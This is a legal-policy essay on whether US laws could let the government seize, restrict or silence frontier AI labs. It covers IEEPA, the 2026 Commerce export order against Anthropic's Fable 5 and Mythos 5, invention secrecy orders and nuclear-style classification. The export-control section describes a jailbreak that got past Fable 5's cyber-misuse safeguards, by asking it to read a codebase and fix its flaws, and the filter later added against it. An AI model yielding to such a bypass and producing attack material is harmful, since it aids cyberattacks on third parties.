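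In the tariff case, Kavanaugh used *Dames & Moore* to argue that courts should not demand clear authorization in a foreign crisis. The majority called the decision "exceedingly narrow", and the Court had disclaimed any general guidelines in the 1981 opinion. The decision would help the government most if a president agreed with China that both countries would pause training, then ordered labs to stop in order to carry out the agreement. The order would then be part of a settlement with a foreign power, as Carter's orders were. But the 1981 ruling depended on Congress's history of letting presidents settle claims by agreement, and Congress has no comparable history of letting them stop private research that way.

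### How IEEPA fits the six demands

To get the weights, officials could cite IEEPA's power to "direct and compel" a "transfer", which in *Dames & Moore* covered bank assets. But those assets belonged to Iran, which had agreed to the deal. If the same words let the president take an American company's property, Congress would hardly have needed to add a separate confiscation power and restrict it to foreign enemies. Officials could more easily demand records. IEEPA lets them require reports under oath and inspect contracts and other papers about foreign interests, so they could find out which investors had rights to the model and which foreign users had access to it.

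IEEPA doesn't give the Pentagon priority over the lab's American customers. A ban on foreign sales would free some computing power, but the lab could use it for its own research.

Officials could forbid the lab to serve foreign customers without a license, then make retraining the model a condition of that license. Requiring the model to refuse to help foreign users with cyberattacks would plausibly deal with a foreign threat, but requiring it to accept the Pentagon's targeting requests would look like leverage for an unrelated purpose, much like the tariffs that the Court of International Trade rejected.

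An order against release could keep the model from foreign users if the exemption for informational materials did not apply. It would not obviously stop a release to Americans or a domestic training run. Officials might also restrict the transfer of research methods to foreigners, but they would have little basis for stopping the lab's American researchers from publishing at home.

IEEPA is least suited to the demand to replace the chief executive. Officials might change the result of a close board election by freezing foreign shareholders' votes, but IEEPA does not let them cast those votes or choose the winner.

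## Can export controls shut down a model?

Export controls avoid IEEPA's main limit, which is that it requires a foreign interest in a company's property. Without declaring an emergency, the government can stop an American company from sending its own technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners at home. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power against Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but within hours Anthropic had cut off every customer worldwide.

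### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use it.

On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, called administration officials after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave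 the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Lutnick required the company to get a license before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable or a second model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* pointed out that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" but didn't mention cybersecurity.

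The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government had overreacted.

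David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave the government's version. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

On June 26, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and extended access to foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic; he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls entirely. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future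 models and computing power for testing them.

### How sharing technology at home becomes an export

The Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018, gave controls on civilian technology with military uses a permanent legal basis (Akin Gump, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018). Since 2001, presidents had kept these controls in force under IEEPA because Congress had let an older law lapse. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something.

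A deemed export is a release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The regulations treat it as an export to that person's country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the company has exported them to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

Companies can usually check public regulations to see whether they need an export license. BIS can also act more quickly and privately by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license for a named item or activity. In August 2022 officials used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a license, and a public rule followed about six weeks later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes this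 pattern as common but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817, is the section of the 2018 act that covers emerging technologies. It requires the president to run an interagency process, with a notice and comment period, to identify new technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce then controls their export and can use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (text from FindLaw).

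### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. An internet address may show which country a user is in but not the user's citizenship, so it can't be used to distinguish a Canadian student in Ohio from her American classmate. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. A check that wrongly admitted one foreign user in a thousand would let in 100,000 of every 100 million foreign users, and the government could treat each as a violation. Willful violations carry the same maximum prison term and fine as under IEEPA, and a company can owe civil penalties even for violations it did not know about.

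Business accounts made the problem worse. The National Law Review warned that an American company might build a model into internal tools that send requests for employees in several countries. Anthropic would see only the company's account. Legion LegalTech, an American firm with developers in Canada, lost access to Fable this way and sued the government on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026).

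In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggested that cutting everyone off may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic might have been able to keep Mythos 5 open to American staff at a few partners, since it already knew who those partners were. It is hard to see what else the company could have done about Fable that night.

A lab that expected such a letter could check its users' passports or immigration documents in advance, then exclude foreign nationals and continue serving Americans. An export order is therefore much more likely to cause a complete shutdown if the lab is unprepared.

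### Does a model's answer count as an export?

Rozenshtein considered three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

| What Commerce controls | Whom the control reaches | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can handle them, and recipients abroad | Ordinary users never receive the weights. |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who obtain, for example, working attack code | Lutnick named no controlled items that such outputs would help someone develop or use. |
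| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user and employee | BIS has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. |

The shutdown makes sense only if export controls cover any use of the model, and that reading has the weakest support in the regulations. A person who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the underlying technology and that potential access is not enough. BIS also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

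The government could answer that a model's outputs reveal more than those of ordinary software. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. But engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. The regulations nonetheless do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This comparison favors Anthropic, but it is not decisive because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

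In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. It had still not become law when BIS issued a rule on November 15 restricting foreign data centers that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questioned whether BIS had the authority for all of the rule. BIS had a better argument there than it did against Anthropic, because the rule concerned physical chips abroad, which US export rules already covered, while Anthropic's weights had stayed in the United States.

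### What the letter covered

Lutnick's letter arguably did not cover ordinary use of the models. It required a license for their "export" or "release", terms that have established meanings in the regulations. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have complied by keeping the weights in the country and away from foreign staff, while still answering foreign customers' questions. The policy analyst Phillips-Robins (2026) argued in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* that there was no export for the letter to restrict.

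But officials had demanded a complete shutdown that same afternoon, so Anthropic had little reason to doubt what they wanted. The second letter also supports the broader reading. Lutnick wrote that trusted partners could now "access" Mythos 5 and lifted the license requirement for them and their foreign employees. They would not have needed an exemption if using the model online had never required a license.

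The legal grounds Lutnick cited also fit the order badly. The military-intelligence regulation applies to a short list of countries, but the order covered British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones. The government could argue that only a worldwide rule would work, because a foreign intelligence service would use an account in a friendly country. That concern is reasonable, but it would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service, and there would then be little reason for the regulation to list countries.

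Section 4817 has a different problem. Its interim controls apply to technology identified through the interagency process, so identification appears to come first. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had completed that process and, if not, why it could skip it. The government could point out that BIS listed AI among possible emerging technologies in a 2018 request for public comments. But listing a whole field in a request for comments is very different from identifying particular models as essential to national security.

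Another possible defense for Anthropic was that the regulations exclude published software. Harvard Law Review considered this defense plausible. If public use of Fable released the model, as the government's theory implies, Anthropic could say it had already released Fable to the world before the letter arrived. But Anthropic did not let users copy the model or pass it on, so a court would probably not consider it published. The defense would be even weaker for Mythos 5, which few people could use.

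In its complaint, Legion also relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which had helped TikTok in 2020. That argument faces an obvious obstacle because the exemption is part of IEEPA, and Lutnick acted under the 2018 act. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was no order left for a judge to block.

### What a formal classification would have required

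Commerce could have classified the models under a category on its public control list, which defines each category in technical terms. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule created such a category in January 2025 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, so the category still formally existed in June. Using it would have meant reviving a policy that the administration had said would stifle innovation. The category also would have covered only the weights, not online use of the model.

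Mayer Brown suggested using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS has yet to classify permanently. In January 2020 BIS used it for software that analyzes satellite and aerial images with AI. To do the same for frontier models, BIS would have needed the agreement of the Defense and State Departments and would have had to publish a technical description of what it was controlling. Any lab whose model met the description would then have needed a license.

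Such a rule might not have affected other labs at first, since no other model had reached the level of Mythos, according to an administration official who spoke to Axios. But a public threshold would have let other labs see when their models were approaching it and let outsiders check whether Fable belonged above it. Officials would also have had to decide how to measure dangerous capability. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the government already tested frontier models but had not published which test results would lead to restrictions.

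### The government's case

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He told members that it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When they asked who had done the evaluation, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He acknowledged that the order had not gone through interagency review but said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

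Kessler was probably right about letters under the military-intelligence regulation, which lets BIS inform a company directly. His answer does not resolve the problem with section 4817, because that section's interagency process concerns which technologies Commerce may control, whatever form the control takes. If a court rejected section 4817 as a basis for the order, the government would have to defend a worldwide order under a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries.

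The government's best argument is that waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late, because nobody can retrieve a capability after an adversary has copied it. Hoefer thought critics underestimated this argument. The critics answered that controlling one model achieves little if others can do the same things. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* that more than 100 security experts and executives made that case to the administration, adding that Chinese models were only months behind. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique were accurate, the jailbreak alone was a poor reason to withdraw Fable.

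Officials may have had another reason. Hoefer mentioned reports that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which would fit the military-intelligence regulation much better than a jailbreak. But the reports came from a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue. Lutnick's letter contained no facts that would let anyone outside the government judge between these explanations.

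A judge might not examine the evidence closely either, because the 2018 act limits judicial review of Commerce's decisions. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary reviews in Trump's June executive order. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael likewise said that export controls could restrain labs (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

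### Could the same power stop training?

The June order stopped a service because Anthropic could not separate the service's foreign users from its American ones. A training run has no customers, and if American staff carry it out in an American data center, no technology leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, so the lab needs no export license. Lutnick's letter also covered any "transfer (in-country)", but the regulations use that phrase for transfers within a foreign country, not within the United States, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* indicated.

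American employees could also keep using a restricted model for research. The hypothetical lab with the six-month lead uses its best model only for its own work, so an order like the June one would leave that work largely intact.

Commerce would have more control over a lab that trained its models partly abroad. Sending weights to a data center in another country is an export in the ordinary sense, and BIS could require a license for it. The lab could move the work to the United States if it found enough chips there. That could take months, so an export order could delay a training run that depended on foreign data centers.

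A lab is more vulnerable through its foreign staff. A letter about the hypothetical lab's unreleased model could bar them from handling its weights and, under the government's broad theory, from using the model at all. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could lock out the researchers needed to fix a safety problem. Anthropic's foreign employees were restricted this way for two weeks while the company worked on its new filter. The damage would depend on how many foreign nationals a lab employed and whether others could do their jobs. It might be smaller at a lab where AI does much of the research, since AI agents have no nationality, but some of the people who direct those agents may be foreign.

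If every researcher were a citizen or permanent resident, an ordinary export order would have almost nothing to restrict. The 2018 act also lets Commerce control what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This can apply even when no controlled item is involved, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). To stop a training run this way, officials would need to connect it to a foreign intelligence service or weapons program. The risk that spies might steal the finished model would probably not be enough, because almost any valuable technology could be stolen.

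Some members of Congress want the government to have a more direct power. In July, House members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy. In September, a bipartisan group of senators debated a bill to block unsafe releases, with a right to challenge the decision in court. The bill had not advanced by late October, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

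### Could it force a lab to hand over its weights?

Export controls are a poor way to obtain a model. The 2018 act lets Commerce forbid transfers and grant exceptions, but it gives the government no general power to make a company hand over technology. Officials could ask for a copy of the weights in return for a license, and a lab losing billions of dollars in foreign sales might agree. But the lab could also refuse, keep the model in the United States and continue its research. The commitments Anthropic announced on June 30 gave the government early access for testing, but not a permanent copy of the weights.

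BIS investigators can demand records and subpoena testimony, which could reveal who had access to a model and where copies of it were. They can also seize goods that someone is trying to export illegally. A company convicted of a willful export violation can forfeit the property involved, potentially including the technology itself. The government could conceivably gain a copy of a lab's weights that way, but only after proving a crime. A lab that kept its weights in the United States and away from foreign staff would be unlikely to have committed one.

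## When can the government keep a private invention secret?

Export controls can stop a lab from sharing its methods with foreigners, but not with other Americans. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government issue a secrecy order, which forbids disclosure of an invention described in a patent application, even inside the United States. An order can cover an invention that a company developed with its own money and without access to classified information. But the government can issue an order only if there is a patent application, and the hypothetical lab has never filed one for its methods.

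Congress first allowed invention secrecy in 1917, but only during war. It dropped the wartime requirement in 1940, then replaced its temporary laws with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) concluded that Congress had never given a rationale for using the power in peacetime.

### From a patent application to a secrecy order

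Patent Office staff with security clearances check applications against defense agencies' lists of sensitive technology. In fiscal year 1979, the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defense agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. In 200 of those cases, the application arrived with security markings.

The procedure for keeping an invention secret depends on whether the government has a property interest in it, for example because it paid for the research under a contract that gave it rights. If it does, the agency concerned can request a secrecy order by itself. If it does not, the Commissioner of Patents shows the patent application to defense agencies when he thinks publication might harm national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*,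 he must issue a secrecy order if the head of one of those agencies concludes that publication would harm national security.

The strictest type of order forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, though it often comes with a permit that relaxes this. A milder type is mainly meant to prevent unlawful exports, and another lets companies with a Pentagon security agreement handle the invention as classified information. All three types cover the invention itself, not just the application, according to *Secrecy Orders* (2022) in the USPTO's manual. Unless the order allows it, a company can't tell employees about the invention if they didn't already know. If the company has told a foreign national about the invention, it must report that person to the USPTO and must not tell them about the order.

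A secrecy order lasts one year, and the Commissioner renews it if the requesting agency says the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime, an order lasts until a year after hostilities end, and during a national emergency declared by the president, it lasts until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 emergency kept orders in force without annual review until March 1979.

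Dozens of national emergencies are in effect today, so under a literal reading of the secrecy provision, every current secrecy order would last for years. The Patent Office nonetheless describes annual renewals as the normal procedure, probably because an emergency activates only the powers the president names, and sanctions emergencies do not usually name the secrecy provision. A president who declared an emergency over AI and named the provision could probably avoid annual renewals.

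### Penalties, appeals and compensation

Anyone who willfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the applicant loses the patent and any claim to compensation. By 1980 the government had never prosecuted anyone under the provision, and no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

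An applicant who objects to a secrecy order must first ask the Patent Office to lift it, for instance because the invention is already public. According to the USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), the office forwards the request to the relevant defense agency for a decision, so the agency that wanted the order effectively judges the objection. An applicant who loses has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the Patent Office lifted the order before the Secretary decided.

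An applicant under a secrecy order can claim compensation for damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention. If the two sides can't agree on a settlement, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more. But the applicant can claim only after the Patent Office says it would grant a patent if not for the order. The government can therefore keep an unpatentable algorithm secret without owing its inventor anything under the act, though the inventor could still try a Fifth Amendment claim.

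Few inventors have been paid. The Defense Department told the House Committee on Government Operations that it had received 29 claims since 1945. It had settled eight and denied ten, and Congress had resolved one with a private bill. Defense agencies argued that a secrecy order caused no damage if the government was the only intended customer and had not used the invention. If there are other potential customers, an applicant may struggle to prove what they would have paid, because the order forbids describing the invention to them.

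### How many inventions are under orders?

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
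| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The last column shows what officials call "John Doe" orders, which cover inventions in which the government has no property interest (Federation of American Scientists, *Invention Secrecy 2017*, 2017). There were none in 2024, so orders against independent inventors did not cause that year's jump in new orders. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders.

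The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so the 2024 total is about one order for every 1,700 applications. These numbers give little indication of how officials would treat an application about automated AI research. The government had not released its then-current criteria for imposing orders when the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* appeared.

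### Two civilian inventions in 1978

The best-known disputes over the act involved cryptography, which was then moving from intelligence agencies into universities and private companies. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented a cipher device that protected computers from intruders. A foundation that handled the university's patents applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation received a secrecy order requested by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government.

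The order didn't explain why the device was dangerous, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal. Davida told Congress that his department might already have sent a technical report on the device to anyone who asked, and that he was now supposed to name the recipients. He worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked it himself.

The university's chancellor asked for help from the National Science Foundation, which had funded Davida's research. Newspapers soon reported the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. The patent foundation had not used the formal remedies, and *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) credits the university administration's efforts for the result. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later said that a mid-level employee had tried to enforce a limit that researchers had already passed.

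Carl Nicolai and his partners received their order at about the same time. They had invented a voice scrambler for radios and telephones that cost about $100, far less than competing devices. According to Time, they had declined the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that they learned of the NSA's role in the order only from their patent attorneys.

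The NSA was divided over the scrambler, according to an internal agency history quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The research and communications security directorates saw no reason to classify the invention, and one senior official thought it was too late to suppress techniques already public. The operations directorate disagreed, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". Nicolai publicly accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order on October 11, 1978, and granted the patent in 1980.

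In both cases, publicity and outside pressure seem to have mattered more than the appeal procedure. Publicity might not help an AI company that depends on Pentagon contracts and is less willing than a professor to complain to newspapers. The orders arrived about six months after the applications, and the inventors had been free to publish until then. Inman acknowledged that the question of an order would not have arisen if Davida had published in academic journals instead of seeking a patent.

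The NSA then invited cryptographers to send it their papers for voluntary review when they submitted them to journals, though they could ignore its advice. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in only two, both of which it resolved with the authors (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The NSA still feared that a paper describing a radical breakthrough might be published anyway. Wallerstein also cautioned that cryptography was unusual because it had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. AI research is far too large for such a system, but reviewing papers from a handful of frontier labs might be manageable.

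### Why the hypothetical lab largely escapes

The act does not let officials make a company apply for a patent, and the Patent Office can screen an invention only if someone applies. The hypothetical lab could publish a paper on its automated research without violating the act.

The lab also has good commercial reasons not to file for patents. Patents usually take years to obtain, and a training method may be out of date by then. A competitor could use a patented method inside its own data center without the lab finding out. A federal appeals court also ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor under patent law, so the lab might not be able to patent a method that AI systems devised with little human contribution.

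The government has also kept its own inventions secret by not filing patent applications. In 1937 the Army's Signal Corps decided that two of the cryptologist William Friedman's inventions were too important for anyone to file applications on them. The House Committee on Government Operations called this the ultimate form of invention secrecy.

If the lab did file, it could not easily undo the decision, because the Patent Office maintains that a secrecy order remains in force even if the applicant abandons the application. The order would also cover any other application that disclosed a significant part of the same invention, so filing on one important technique could restrict what the lab said about several related projects. Because a patent application must explain how to reproduce the invention, filing would also give defense agencies a useful description of the method, though not the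 model's weights.

A secrecy order on an outsider's patent application could also restrict a lab. The criminal penalty applies to anyone who knowingly discloses an invention under such an order, not just to the applicant. If a competitor had independently applied for a patent on the lab's method and the lab learned of an order on that application, prosecutors could argue that the lab had to keep the method secret too. The lab would reply that it was disclosing its own work, and it is unclear which side would win.

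### Filing for a patent abroad

A company can't avoid the act by taking an American invention straight to a foreign patent office. It needs a foreign-filing license from the US Patent Office unless six months have passed since it applied for a US patent. A US application counts as a request for a license. A company can also request one without applying for a US patent, but the request still discloses the invention to American officials.

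Filing abroad without a license can cost the company its US patent, and a willful violation carries the same criminal penalties as breaking a secrecy order. Once a secrecy order is in force, the six-month rule no longer applies, and the company needs specific permission to file abroad. The mildest type of order allows filing in some of the 18 countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States, including Britain, Japan and Germany.

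The license requirement restricts foreign patent filings, which the hypothetical lab has no reason to make. It would not stop the lab from sending its methods to an office abroad as trade secrets. Officials would have to use export controls to prevent that.

### Could an order stop the lab from using its own method?

A secrecy order restricts disclosing an invention but not using it. In the 1960s Conductron, a Michigan company, made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 military aircraft while its patent application was under an order. The company complained that it could not tell most engineers in government and industry that the material existed. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, but the secrecy order lasted until 1975.

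A ban on disclosure can destroy a business that needs to explain its invention to investors or customers. In the 1950s, David Pelton Moore, a patent attorney and inventor, was negotiating with the United Mine Workers for money to produce his rubber-based explosive. He testified that the union lost interest because a secrecy order barred him from describing the invention to anyone who did not already know about it.

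A frontier lab could keep more of its business running. Employees who already knew the method could still use it to train models, and customers could use the finished models online without learning how the lab trained them. In 1950, a Navy lawyer made a similar point about a secret ship paint. He said he could give anyone a barrel of it with little risk that they would soon work out how to make it, but a patent application "tells the complete story". Releasing a model's weights would be riskier, since outsiders could examine them for clues about the training method.

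As the lab grew, it would need permission to explain the method to new researchers, investors, outside safety testers and any cloud company staff who had to understand it. Waiting for permission could slow the lab's work, but a secrecy order would not forbid a training run. The order might even prolong the lab's lead by making it harder for competitors to learn the method.

If the lab had not applied for a patent, officials who wanted to silence it would need another legal basis. Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, told Congress in 1980 that courts might in rare cases block a disclosure that gravely endangered national defense. But if the person holding the information had no agreement or special relationship with the government, he said, the government might have no remedy unless a statute provided one or the danger was extraordinary.

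## Could AI research be made secret by law, as nuclear research was?

Federal officials generally can't classify a private company's research, however important it is to national security. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009 and which sets the current rules, an official can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it. The official must also expect its disclosure to damage national security, and the information must fit a listed category, such as technology related to national security. Methods for automating AI research could easily fit that category. But the hypothetical lab developed its methods with its own money, so the government neither owns nor controls them.

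"Control" has a narrow meaning here. In a 1995 predecessor order, the White House defined it as an agency's authority to regulate access to information it originated. A lab's methods do not come under government control just because the lab operates in the United States.

The president could remove the ownership requirement, since it is only part of an executive order. But that would not bind researchers who have never agreed to keep government secrets. A president who tried to silence them without a statute would be making policy for private citizens, which Justice Black objected to in the steel seizure case. The Espionage Act of 1917 applies to everyone, but courts have generally read it to protect defense information that the government itself keeps secret.

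### How a government contract could change this

The order covers information produced for the government, so a contract can bring some of a lab's work under it. If the Pentagon paid the lab to develop a training method for a classified program, officials could classify the method, and employees would need security clearances to work on it. A contract to use an existing model would have much less effect, because the lab built that model for its own purposes.

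Federal rules for cleared contractors also limit when the government can classify research that a company does at its own expense. The research must incorporate classified information the company has already seen, or the government must first acquire a proprietary interest in it. Officials could therefore offer to buy rights in the lab's methods. If the lab refused to sell, they would again need a law that let them take property.

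Training a model on classified data would blur the boundary. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies do this for military versions of their models, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The training would take place in approved data centers, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need clearances in the rare cases when they saw it. The government could plausibly classify the resulting weights because they would incorporate its secrets. The original model would contain none of those secrets, so the lab could keep selling it. But an engineer who learned something general about training from the military version might not be able to use it in the lab's other work.

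Officials can also classify their own tests. President Trump's June 2026 executive order created a classified process for deciding which models are powerful enough for review, according to the Blaze Media opinion article *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House said in August 2026 it would not publish the details of its evaluation framework. A lab that learned the threshold in confidence would have to keep it secret, but it could still publish a paper on how it trained a model that crossed the threshold.

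### Knowledge that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act, which became law in August 1946, restricted nearly all information about atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, had restricted technical information but left basic science free. Legislators found it difficult to draw a line between the two, according to Quist's history of government secrecy, *Security Classification of Information*. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 also increased support for strict controls.

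The 1946 act called this information Restricted Data. Congress replaced the act in 1954 but changed the definition only slightly, mainly by adding the design of weapons. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* lists the three subjects the definition covers: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified.

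Information on these subjects is secret as soon as someone produces it, without any official deciding that it should be, so people call it "born secret" or "born classified". This applies no matter who produced the information or paid for the work. A physicist who worked out a new weapon design at home would have created Restricted Data, and Quist notes that such a person might not be allowed to keep it without a clearance. The act forbids her to share the idea with unauthorized people, though not to have it. If she had reason to believe that sharing it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, she could face up to ten years in prison, or life if she intended that result.

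Congress combined this secrecy with control of nuclear material. Under the 1946 act, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, owned all fissionable material in the country. The 1954 act let companies own reactors under license, but the government kept title to the nuclear material until Congress changed the law in 1964. Congress also deleted its finding that government ownership was essential to security, according to the U.S. Code notes. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the government can still suspend licenses, take back nuclear material and operate licensed facilities, but must pay just compensation. No existing law gives the government such direct power over data centers.

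The act also bars patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons. Anyone who invents something useful for producing or using nuclear material must report it to the government within 180 days unless a patent application describes it by then. The main gap in the law on secrecy orders is that an inventor, such as the hypothetical lab, can avoid an order by not applying for a patent. The reporting duty closes that gap for nuclear inventions.

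Inventors who lose patent rights under the Atomic Energy Act can seek compensation or an award. In 1953 the government paid Enrico Fermi and his colleagues about $300,000 for using their process, patented in 1940, for making radioactive substances with slow neutrons. An AI law could include similar compensation for labs that lost control of their methods, though agreeing on a price would be much harder.

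### How the government treated private nuclear research

In the 1960s the AEC gave four companies permits to do private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. It later asked the companies to stop, and they did, according to Quist. The companies depended on AEC permits for access to Restricted Data, so the AEC had more leverage over them than it would have had over a company working entirely from public sources.

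KMS Fusion was closer to an independent research company, though it too had government connections. Its chief scientist, Keith Brueckner, had worked at Los Alamos and become interested in using lasers to start nuclear fusion. According to Scienceline, the AEC showed no interest in his ideas, so he studied them with Defense Department money and then sought private backing from the entrepreneur Keeve Siegel. Heating and compressing a fuel pellet with lasers involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb, so the work raised questions about Restricted Data.

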